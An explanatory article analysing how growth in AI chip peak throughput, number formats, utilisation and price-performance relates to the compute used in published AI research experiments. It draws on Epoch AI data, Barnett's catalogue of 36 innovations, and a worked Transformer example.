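# How growth in hardware throughput relates to the compute used in AI experiments

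## What are hardware throughput and experiment compute, and how are they linked?

Hardware throughput is the rate at which computer chips do arithmetic. Experiment compute is the total arithmetic that AI researchers use in runs that test ideas, as opposed to runs that produce a finished model. Both have grown a lot since the early 2010s. The growth in experiment size could come from better chips or from researchers choosing to use more chips for longer.

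OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI linked the rise to its researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, but said its available compute had also grown significantly. Faster chips, more chips and quicker coding could each explain part of the rise. The number of experiments does not show how much each factor contributed or how large each experiment was.

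### The units and the compute identity

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the total arithmetic a computation used, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures a rate. The two are often confused because their names are similar, but they differ as distance differs from speed. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.

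A chip's peak throughput is its theoretical maximum FLOP/s. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. Fewer bits give less precision but allow more operations per second. The data sheet for one widely used chip, NVIDIA's *Tesla P100* (2016), lists a peak of 5.3 TFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 10.6 with 32-bit numbers and 21.2 with 16-bit numbers. A researcher can therefore double the peak on the same chip by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

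Real workloads run below a chip's peak throughput, and utilisation is the fraction of the peak they achieve. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory or, when many chips share a job, from each other. Some calculations also split badly across the parts of a chip. *Estimation*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models and the compute behind them, puts typical utilisation in large multi-chip training runs at around 30–50%. For *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI asked a couple of PhD students about their habits, and the usual answer was along the lines of "I press the train button and wait". Researchers who make no effort to optimise probably get lower utilisation.

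These quantities fit together in one identity:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak throughput per chip × utilisation × running time in seconds

A project's hardware capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the peak throughput of each. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models so that developers can check whether they have crossed the compute thresholds in EU law.

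Hardware progress improves peak throughput per chip. Researchers choose the number of chips and the running time within their budget. Utilisation depends on both software and hardware, since better software and faster memory can each raise it. Number format depends on both hardware and choice, since a researcher can only choose 8-bit arithmetic on a chip that supports it.

The identity is an accounting relation and doesn't show why its terms change. If the price of a chip halves and a lab therefore buys twice as many, the identity shows only that the number of chips doubled. That doubling looks like a choice, although cheaper hardware prompted it.

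### A worked case: the Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. The team trained its models on a single machine with eight P100 chips. Each chip could perform 10.6 TFLOP/s, giving the machine a hardware capacity of 84.8 TFLOP/s.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study of the compute behind 36 innovations, estimates that the training runs in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. At a peak of 84.8 trillion operations per second, that much computation would take roughly 470,000 seconds, or 5.5 days, at full utilisation and about 16 days at one-third utilisation.

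One-third utilisation is about right, judging by the running times in the paper. The base model took 12 hours to train and the big model took 3.5 days. Vaswani and colleagues published results for the base model and 18 variants of it on English–German translation, with changes such as fewer layers or no dropout (a technique against overfitting). They also trained a base model for English–French, and a big model for each language pair. If every variant took as long as the base model, that makes 20 runs of 12 hours and two of 3.5 days, or 17 days in all.

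The total is a lower bound, however, because Barnett counted only the runs that appear in the paper, and researchers rarely publish their failures. Vaswani and colleagues list 18 model variants in their published table, but in their note on contributions they credit their co-author Niki Parmar with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants".

The same team could run the whole set of experiments in a little over four hours on eight H100s, a much later Nvidia chip with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, at one-third utilisation. Alternatively, the team could keep the machine busy for the original 16 days and use 93 times as much compute. A factor of two in that 93 comes from the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which the P100 also supported. Whether experiment compute stays flat or rises 93-fold depends on what the researchers do with the time they save.

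### Experiments, final training runs and R&D compute

When people talk about the compute "used to train" a model, they usually mean the final training run, which produces the released version. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes that run as the last step in a long process of exploration. Before it, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. R&D compute covers all of this, including final training runs. Experiment compute is the part used to test ideas.

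Outsiders can seldom measure experiment compute separately from other compute. For example, reports on OpenAI's finances for 2024 gave separate figures for "training" and "research" compute, but Epoch AI added the two together as R&D compute because it did not know how OpenAI distinguished them. Training spending might well include the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run.

The compute used for final training runs is a poor proxy for experiment compute, because the two can move in opposite directions. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, including experiments. It inferred this from OpenAI's projected R&D spending, which rose sharply between 2024 and 2025, rather than from a measurement of the experiments themselves.

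The usual rules for counting AI compute also leave out experiments. Epoch AI advises against counting the runs in which researchers adjust a system before settling on its final form, partly because hardly anyone reports them. The European Commission tells developers they need not count exploratory research if it improves the model only through what people learn from it. Both rules make sense for their purposes, but they mean that the best records of AI compute omit most of the compute used in experiments.

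Spending figures are also an imperfect measure of experiment compute, because a dollar of experiments buys fewer actual operations than a dollar of final training. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less fully than final training runs do, due to failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs.

### Two ways to estimate FLOP

Developers often do not publish how many FLOP they used, so outsiders have to estimate the number. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues credit the two standard estimation methods to a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez.

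One method is to count the model's operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model costs about two FLOP per parameter. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six in total:

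total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

In an example from the European Commission, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, regardless of which chips are used.

The other method is to multiply chip-hours by peak throughput and utilisation, as in the identity above. OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image-generating model Image GPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100 has a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Both the number format and the utilisation are guesses. For MedBERT, a model whose developers used one V100 for a week and did not report the number format, Epoch AI estimates that the missing details could change the answer by a factor of four.

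Epoch AI prefers counting operations where possible, because utilisation is hard to estimate. For a handful of models where both methods could be used, the estimates differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. Software that measures operations directly would be better, but the tools Epoch AI tried were unreliable for training.

The gap is wider for the Transformer paper. Vaswani and colleagues used chip time to estimate that training their big model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, but they assumed that a P100 sustains 9.5 TFLOP/s, an unrealistic 90% of its peak. Epoch AI counted operations and got 7.0 × 10^18, less than a third as much. Its count is probably a little low, since it gives the model's attention layers an input of 64 numbers where the published design has 1,024. Correcting this raises the count to about 9.3 × 10^18, and the six-FLOP rule gives 9.6 × 10^18. These counts imply a utilisation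 of between 27% and 37% of peak for the eight P100s over 3.5 days of training.

So two plausible estimates of the compute used in one well-documented run can differ by a factor of three. An error that large is serious for a single paper, but it matters less for a trend in which compute grows by several orders of magnitude, as long as the errors don't drift over time.

Neither method adjusts for number format. Epoch AI and the European Commission both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. When researchers switch to a shorter format and keep their chips just as busy, measured compute rises, even though each operation is less precise.

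### Growth factors, doubling times and log shares

Researchers describe growth in compute as a yearly growth factor, a doubling time, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log (growth factor). A yearly growth factor of 4 therefore means that compute doubles every six months, or grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude per year. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of milestone models doubled about every 20 months before 2010, a yearly factor of 1.5, and about every six months between 2010 and 2022, a yearly factor of 4.

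Growth in experiment compute can be divided among its causes. For example, a hypothetical lab's experiment compute would quadruple in a year if its chips became 1.5 times as fast, it used twice as many of them, and its experiments ran for a third longer, with utilisation unchanged (1.5 × 2 × 4/3 = 4).

| Factor | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput per chip | 1.5× | 20.5 months | 29% |
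| Number of chips | 2× | 12 months | 50% |
| Running time | 1.33× | 29 months | 21% |
| Total experiment compute | 4× | 6 months | 100% |

The three increases of 50%, 100% and 33% add up to 183%, but the total rose by 300% because the factors multiply each other. The remainder can't be assigned to any one factor. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the factors' log shares add up to 100%. The log share of better chips is log 1.5 / log 4, or 29%. Epoch AI uses this calculation to divide up the growth of final training runs.

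If the invented lab keeps up its pace for five years, its experiment compute grows 1,024-fold. With the same improvement in chips but no increase in their number or running time, it grows 7.6-fold. A log share of 29% therefore does not mean that better chips alone would have delivered 29% of the compute.

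## How fast has AI hardware improved from one generation to the next?

From the P100 in 2016 to the H100 in 2022, the peak throughput of Nvidia's leading AI chip rose about 6-fold for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The increase is about 93-fold if researchers switch from 32-bit arithmetic on the P100 to 16-bit arithmetic on the H100, using specialised circuits that the P100 lacked.

### Nvidia's chips from the P100 to the GB300

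Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. Nvidia's circuits for this are called Tensor Cores, and the general term is matrix units. An ordinary core on an Nvidia chip does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while a first-generation Tensor Core, introduced with the V100 in 2017, does 64 of each, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Later generations handle larger matrices and shorter number formats.

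| Chip | Year | 32-bit, ordinary cores (TFLOP/s) | 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit (TFLOP/s) | 4-bit (TFLOP/s) | Approximate price (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 10.6 | 21.2 | – | – | $7,700 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | – | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 310 | 620 | – | $13,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 2,000 | – | $26,000 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 90 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | $37,000 |
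| GB300 | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | $42,000 |

From the V100 on, the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit peaks are for the matrix units. Most of the peaks come from Epoch AI's hardware database, which covers more than 180 chips and draws on manufacturers' data sheets. The 4-bit peaks follow from NVIDIA's statement that 4-bit arithmetic runs at twice the 8-bit rate on Blackwell chips such as the GB200, and at three times that rate on Blackwell Ultra chips such as the GB300. The GB300's 8-bit peak is assumed to be twice its 16-bit peak, as is usual. None of the peaks includes sparsity, a feature that doubles the advertised throughput of recent chips when at least two of every four numbers are zero.

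Prices are much less certain, because Nvidia rarely publishes them and big customers negotiate their own. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The other prices follow from Epoch AI's estimates of each chip's performance per dollar relative to the H100, except the P100's, which follows from Epoch AI's comparison of that chip with the GB300.

Progress has been very uneven across number formats. The GB300 has the same 16-bit peak as the GB200 and a slightly lower ordinary 32-bit peak, but its 4-bit peak is 50% higher. For 8-bit integer arithmetic, which is separate from the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in the table, Epoch AI's database lists 5,000 trillion operations per second for the GB200 and 160 trillion for Blackwell Ultra. Blackwell Ultra also has few units for 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientists need but which hardly matters to AI companies. Del Sozzo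 and colleagues presume that Nvidia used the transistors this freed up for other formats.

The chips have also become bigger. The power rating of Nvidia's best data-centre chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Since Blackwell, Nvidia has joined multiple pieces of silicon and sold them as a single chip. If it sold the pieces separately, some of the growth in throughput per chip would count as growth in the number of chips.

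### From the P100 to the H100

The two peaks are six years apart, from 2016 to 2022, so the yearly growth factor is the sixth root of their ratio:

| What the researcher runs | P100 (TFLOP/s) | H100 (TFLOP/s) | Ratio | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit on ordinary cores, both chips | 10.6 | 67 | 6.3 | 1.36× |
| The fastest 16-bit arithmetic on each chip | 21.2 | 989 | 47 | 1.90× |
| 32-bit on the P100, 16-bit matrix units on the H100 | 10.6 | 989 | 93 | 2.13× |

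Epoch AI dates the P100 to April 2016 and the H100 to September 2022, nearly six and a half years apart. Over that longer period, the rates fall to 1.33×, 1.81× and 2.02×.

The 93-fold gain is the product of three factors. Ordinary arithmetic became 6.3 times as fast, and the H100's ordinary cores gained by the same factor in 16-bit as in 32-bit. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers adds a factor of 2, and matrix units add a factor of 7.4. On a log scale, these factors account for 41%, 15% and 44% of the gain, so more than half of it came from using 16-bit numbers and matrix units.

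Epoch AI reached a similar split across a much wider range of chips, concluding that matrix units and shorter number formats account for about half of the improvement since those formats appeared. On average, 16-bit matrix arithmetic was about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit was about 13 times as fast. Epoch AI says the H100 is 59 times faster in 8-bit than in 32-bit, but the peak speeds in its own database give a factor of 30. The higher figure holds only if one counts the speedup from sparsity.

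A researcher can move to 16-bit matrix units only once. After the H100, the 16-bit peak rose from 989 to 2,500 TFLOP/s in three years, or 1.36× a year, the same rate at which ordinary arithmetic had improved before. Someone who also managed to move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers would see a 15-fold rise, or 2.5× a year. But 4-bit numbers have few bits left to remove, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats can keep getting shorter. They also doubt that chips will keep improving at the rates of the past two decades.

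### Why published growth rates differ

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compared the improvement of AI chips in general with that of the chips in leading AI supercomputers. Across AI chips in general, peak throughput grew 1.28× a year in 32-bit arithmetic (90% interval 1.24 to 1.32) and 1.38× in 16-bit (1.28 to 1.48). The chips in the leading supercomputers improved faster, at 1.6× a year (1.5 to 1.7), based on 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when they started running, between 2019 and early 2025.

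The likely reason, according to Pilz and colleagues, is that leading systems use leading chips, while a trend across all chips includes many cheaper ones. Nvidia's L4, released in March 2023, has a 16-bit peak of 120 TFLOP/s, about an eighth of the H100's. It lowers the general trend, but nobody building one of the world's largest training clusters would choose it. The V100 supplied more than 90% of the installed performance in the supercomputer dataset from 2019 to 2021. The A100 then became the main chip, and the H100's share had passed 50% by July 2024.

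Buying the best chips raises the level of performance, but it raises the growth rate only if the best chips improve faster than the rest or buyers become more selective. There is some evidence for both. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's top chip of each year improved by 69% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 62% for all its data-centre chips. Epoch AI found, in an earlier dataset of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, that throughput doubled every 2.0 years among those used in machine learning and every 2.3 years overall. It suspected that AI labs were spending more to get top chips. The samples were too small to rule out chance, but if Epoch AI is right, part of the apparent hardware progress in leading systems comes from this change in spending.

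The two rates also use somewhat different measures of throughput. Epoch AI now puts its general 16-bit trend at 36% a year. That trend mostly follows ordinary cores, while the supercomputer figures use the higher peak throughput of the matrix units. From the V100 to the H100, 16-bit throughput grew about 4-fold on ordinary cores and about 8-fold on matrix units.

Even the 1.6× figure depends on the method. Summit, the leading AI supercomputer at the start of 2019, used V100s. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, used H100s and H200s, which both have a 16-bit peak 8 times the V100's. Over those six years, that is a gain of only 1.4× a year. The fitted line is steeper because progress comes in steps, and comparing the first and last machines includes the flat stretch at each end, when builders were still installing the same chip.

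Del Sozzo and colleagues found much higher growth rates than Epoch AI did. They studied 102 Nvidia data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025 and measured growth of 62% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 51% in 32-bit. They left out other manufacturers and consumer graphics cards on the grounds that most AI work runs on Nvidia's data-centre chips. Unlike Epoch AI, they also combined ordinary cores and matrix units into a single series, always using the faster of the two, because both compete for the same space on the chip.

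Neither approach is wrong, but pooling counts the arrival of matrix units as growth in speed at a fixed format, and the format is not quite fixed in either series. The "32-bit" series switches in 2020 to TF32, a format for matrix units that has only 19 bits. The 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so its growth also includes the one-time doubling in speed from switching to shorter numbers.

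The highest rate cited is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 Nvidia presented it as a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 TFLOP/s on Blackwell, or 2.4× a year. The P100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the Blackwell figure is for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Removing the factor of 4 for shorter numbers and the factor of 2 for sparsity leaves a 130-fold gain, or 1.84× a year, much of which came from the one-time addition of matrix units.

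The right growth rate for studying experiments depends on which chips and arithmetic researchers used. A team that went from 32-bit arithmetic on P100s in 2017 to 16-bit matrix units on H100s in 2023 got a 93-fold rise in peak throughput per chip. The rise to the H100 was only 8-fold for a team that had already used matrix units on the V100.

### Performance per dollar

A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much does not let researchers buy more computation on a fixed budget. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or 1.49× a year over nine years.

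Epoch AI also tracked performance per dollar from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total peak performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models from several manufacturers, by what buyers had spent in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sold in large numbers count for more. A trend line through the 12 quarters rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still listed that rate in November 2026.

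The smooth rate averages over a period of slow growth and a jump. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year, although companies kept buying far more chips. The H100 dominated sales during that time, and its price fell slowly. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over, rising from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, compared with a 23% gain the year before. A trend fitted to one slow period and one jump is a weak basis for a forecast. Using only the first and last quarters gives a growth rate of about 40% a year.

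Number formats complicate this series too. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. For most chips, the format doesn't affect the score, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The H100 scores about 16,000 in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic (in units of a trillion bit-operations per second). The GB300 is an exception, scoring 40,000 in 16-bit and 60,000 in 4-bit. The P100 scores about 340, so the GB300 scores "roughly 200 times" as high only in 4-bit.

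Per dollar, the GB300 offers 2.33 times the H100's performance on Epoch AI's measure, but only about 1.55 times in 16-bit arithmetic. Its predecessor, the GB200, offers 1.76 times on both measures. On paper, the GB300 is therefore slightly worse value than the GB200 for a lab that trains in 16-bit. From the P100 to the GB300, performance per dollar grew by about 1.41× a year in 16-bit arithmetic and by less than 1.04× a year in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

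Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that throughput per dollar grew 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31% a year for 32-bit, without adjusting for inflation. They had to exclude about a third of their chips because they lacked prices for them. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for leading chips was 30% a year. A range of 30% to 50% a year covers most of the recent estimates for the number formats that AI researchers use.

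Google and Amazon design chips for their own use and pay only what their manufacturing partners charge. At that cost, Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Part of the difference is that Nvidia's price includes its profit margin, so an outside customer renting the TPU would get a smaller advantage.

### From peak to achieved throughput

Chips run below their peak partly because data sheets assume a boost clock speed, which a chip can hold only briefly before it exceeds its power and temperature limits. Memory is the more persistent problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers, grew by 23% a year while 16-bit throughput grew by 62%. The P100 could do about 29 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. If that ratio grows by 32.5% a year, as it did on average across their dataset,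 it rises about 17-fold in a decade. Work that reuses each number many times, such as multiplying large matrices, can still keep the chip busy, but other work leaves a growing share of it idle.

MLPerf Training, a set of industry benchmarks, shows how much of the improvement reaches users by measuring how long a system takes to train a given model to a set accuracy. In November 2025, 2,560 Blackwell chips completed the benchmark based on Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B in 18.79 minutes. NVIDIA reported that this was 3 times as fast as the same number of chips from Hopper, the H100's generation. The GB200's theoretical 4-bit peak is 5 times the H100's 8-bit peak. The GB300's is 7.5 times the H100's, and NVIDIA measured speedups of a little over 4 times on the same model and nearly 5 times on a smaller fine-tuning task. These speedups were well below the increases in peak throughput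 between the chips' fastest formats, but above the 2.5-fold increase in 16-bit throughput.

New number formats also take time to become useful. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, but the first MLPerf training results to use 4-bit arithmetic came 20 months later. Even in those runs, Nvidia's engineers used 8-bit for the last few training steps to protect accuracy. The switch to 4-bit and better software together raised performance per Blackwell chip by 42% over the previous MLPerf round. In that earlier round, then, Blackwell was only about 2.1 times as fast as Hopper.

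Software improvements alone can raise throughput as much as a year of hardware progress. In June 2026, Nvidia reported that the GB300's throughput in training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, had risen in three months from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s on unchanged chips, or from 26% to 33% of the 8-bit peak. Among other things, the engineers removed pauses in which the chips waited for instructions from a central processor, and moved part of the model from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The benefit varied a lot between models, with one group of changes speeding up DeepSeek-V3 by 8% and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B by 93%. Researchers who test a new model design don't have Nvidia's engineers tuning the code for it, so their experiments probably gain less from a new chip than these benchmarks do.

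Connecting chips also reduces their performance somewhat. When Nvidia went from 512 to 5,120 Blackwell chips on the Llama benchmark, the work ran 8.5 times as fast, which is 85% of the ideal speed-up. Larger memory reduces this loss because each chip can hold more of the model and spends less time waiting for the others. Nvidia credits memory, along with a higher power limit, for the GB300 training faster than the GB200 even though their peak 16-bit throughput is identical.

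Peak and achieved throughput grow at the same rate if utilisation stays the same. The P100s that trained the Transformer in 2017 ran at roughly a third of their 32-bit peak, or about 3.5 TFLOP/s each, and the GB300s in a June 2026 run reached a third of their 8-bit peak. Achieved throughput per chip therefore rose about 470-fold in nine years, or 2× a year, in line with the peaks of the formats in use. This comparison favours the GB300 because Nvidia tuned that run as a showcase. Comparing the GB300's 4-bit peak with the P100's 32-bit peak gives 1,400-fold, which overstates the growth in achieved throughput.

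Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, debuted in MLPerf in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reported up to twice the training performance of Blackwell Ultra on the benchmark with the largest gain. Koparkar (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Vera Rubin does more than 10 times as much work per watt as the previous generation for AI agents.

Running a trained model depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, which FLOP/s doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Peak throughput may therefore understate hardware improvement for experiments that mostly run models instead of training them.

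## How fast is the compute used in published experiments growing?

The compute used to develop published AI innovations grew about 2.5× a year between 2015 and 2024, according to Barnett, whose July 2025 study was the first to measure it. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did the study to help determine whether legal caps on compute would slow the invention of better algorithms.

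### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett started from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, two open models whose developers had described their training in detail. Both build on earlier versions, so he examined five models in all. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He counted an innovation if one of the models used it or if the developers cited it as the inspiration for something they used, regardless of how often other researchers cited it. The list includes changes to model architecture, ways of preparing text, and nine methods for spreading training over many chips.

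For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper, estimated the FLOP used to train every model in it, and added them up. The total includes ablations, which are runs that remove or change one component to see what it contributes. He also recorded the hardware capacity. When a paper gave too little detail, he sometimes got figures from its authors. These six rows show the range:

| Innovation | Date | Total FLOP | Hardware capacity (TFLOP/s) |
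|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | August 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO (divides training data structures among chips to save memory) | October 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (computes attention with less memory traffic) | May 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| FP8-LM (trains with 8-bit numbers) | October 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 15,824 |
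| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens ahead) | April 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not available |

### The growth rates

Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP. Across the other 27, Barnett found that FLOP grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), doubling about every nine months. Hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year (interval 1.44 to 2.76), doubling about every 11 months.

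Papers vary widely around the trend. Experiments on a 2019 method for removing duplicate lines of text and a 2024 method for balancing work inside a model each used 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of Barnett's published values closely reproduces both of his growth rates, but publication date explains only about half of the variation in FLOP. Papers typically fall roughly a factor of ten above or below the line.

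The growth rates for FLOP and capacity come from different sets of papers. The capacity trend uses 23 innovations, eight of which used negligible FLOP. The FLOP trend includes 12 innovations with no capacity figure, all published since 2022 and most of them very large. None of the eight innovations from 2024 has a capacity figure, so the capacity trend stops in November 2023, while the FLOP trend runs to the end of 2024. If FLOP really did grow faster than capacity, researchers must have kept their chips busy for longer or used them more efficiently.

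The gap between FLOP growth and capacity growth disappears when the samples match. If the FLOP trend also stops at the end of 2023, its growth rate falls to 2.1× a year, about the same as capacity's. Among the 15 innovations with both figures, FLOP grew about 1.75× a year and capacity about 1.84×. The catalogue therefore gives no good reason to think that experiments have been getting longer.

The FLOP growth rate is less sensitive to other changes to the sample. At least six of the eight innovations from 2024 came from the developers of the two models, including five from DeepSeek. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and in-house teams may have more chips than the academics who wrote three of the four oldest papers. But the growth rate is still 2.4× without DeepSeek's five innovations, and 2.3× without the three papers from before 2018 that have a FLOP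 estimate.

### Large clusters, little arithmetic

ZeRO needed 50,000 TFLOP/s of hardware, almost 600 times as much as the Transformer, but used negligible FLOP in total. It changes where a training run stores its data without changing the results of the calculation, so there was no need to train a model to the end to check that it still learned. The experiments needed the large cluster only long enough to run a few training steps and measure speed and memory use.

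Eight of the nine innovations with negligible FLOP do mathematically equivalent work more efficiently. Of these, a 2021 method for combining several ways of dividing up a model used the most capacity, at 479,232 TFLOP/s. The ninth, SentencePiece, is software for splitting text into tokens and has no capacity figure.

Even when an experiment uses a non-negligible number of FLOP, that number can be small for the size of its cluster. The experiments on context parallelism, a 2023 method for splitting long texts across chips, used 400,000 TFLOP/s of hardware and 9.65 × 10^20 FLOP. At peak throughput, that hardware could do the arithmetic in 40 minutes. The experiments on RMSNorm, a 2019 method for keeping the numbers inside a model at a stable scale, used a seventh as many FLOP, but their hardware would have needed more than ten days at peak throughput.

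A researcher with eight fast chips and plenty of time may be able to test a new architecture or training objective, but not methods for large clusters. Testing an architecture or objective means training models, so it depends more on total FLOP, while testing methods for large clusters is limited by capacity. A single growth rate for "experiment compute" doesn't distinguish between these two limits.

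### Can cheaper compute explain the growth?

Barnett compared his two growth rates with growth in price-performance, which he put at about 1.3× a year using Epoch AI's hardware data. If researchers had spent the same amount on each innovation, cheaper compute alone would have made FLOP grow about 1.3× a year. FLOP grew 2.53× a year, so spending per innovation must have grown about 1.9× a year. Barnett concludes that cheaper compute can't be the only cause of the growth in FLOP.

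The strength of this argument depends on the 1.3× figure. Epoch AI's older method divided the full cost of an eight-chip Nvidia server by eight and adjusted for inflation. Its newer rate covers only the chips and is 1.49× a year since 2023, or 1.45× in dollars not adjusted for inflation, which research budgets use. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a 16-bit rate of 1.41×, and a slightly lower rate for the top chips, whose prices rose faster.

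These figures may all be too low for researchers who changed number format during the period. Barnett lists the Transformer team's P100s at their 32-bit peak, while ZeRO's 50,000 TFLOP/s equals the 16-bit peak of 400 V100s. For a team that moved from 32-bit arithmetic on the P100 to 16-bit matrix units on the H100, peak throughput per chip rose 93-fold and the price per chip rose about 3.4-fold, so price-performance rose about 1.74× a year.

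| Measure of price-performance | Yearly growth | Implied growth in spending per innovation | Log share of FLOP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure used by Barnett | 1.30× | 1.95× | 28% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 1.41× | 1.79× | 37% |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.70× | 43% |
| P100 in 32-bit to H100 in 16-bit | 1.74× | 1.45× | 60% |

Barnett's conclusion still holds for FLOP, since even the lower end of his interval, 1.86×, is above every price-performance figure in the table. But cheaper compute may explain 60% of the growth instead of 28%. How far FLOP growth exceeds price-performance growth also depends on the sample, because for the 15 innovations with both figures, FLOP grew no faster than the price-performance in the last row.

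The case is weaker for hardware capacity because the lower end of that interval, 1.44×, is below two of the four price-performance figures. Cheaper compute could therefore in principle account for all of the growth.

Peak throughput per chip grew 2.13× a year from the P100 in 32-bit to the H100 in 16-bit, almost exactly as fast as capacity in Barnett's catalogue. A team could have kept up with the capacity trend by replacing eight old chips with eight new ones, though the new ones would have cost more than three times as much. Better chips are therefore enough to explain the trend if teams kept the same number of chips, but probably not if they kept the same budget.

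### What published papers leave out

Barnett counted only published experiments, so his totals are lower bounds on the compute researchers used. An innovation could require less compute than his totals, since a more careful team might have managed with less. His growth rate is right only if the proportion of compute left out of papers stayed constant over time, and nobody has measured whether it did.

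Papers may report less compute than the research used. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) surveyed lead authors who had published on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. For 140 papers, it compared the number of GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) reported in the paper with the number the author gave in the survey. The author's number was higher for 46% of the papers and lower for 15%. Some authors explained that the extra GPUs might have gone to experiments they left out, or that they had reported only the set-up that supported most of their experiments.

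Failed runs may account for less of the missing compute than one would expect from their number. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute behind the speech model Moshi. The project's 1,472 failed runs took about a tenth of development compute, and its 80 ablation runs took about the same amount. The average ablation therefore used roughly 18 times as much compute as the average failed run, presumably because developers notice many failures early and stop them. This is only one project, and a company that trains much larger models may lose more compute to each failure.

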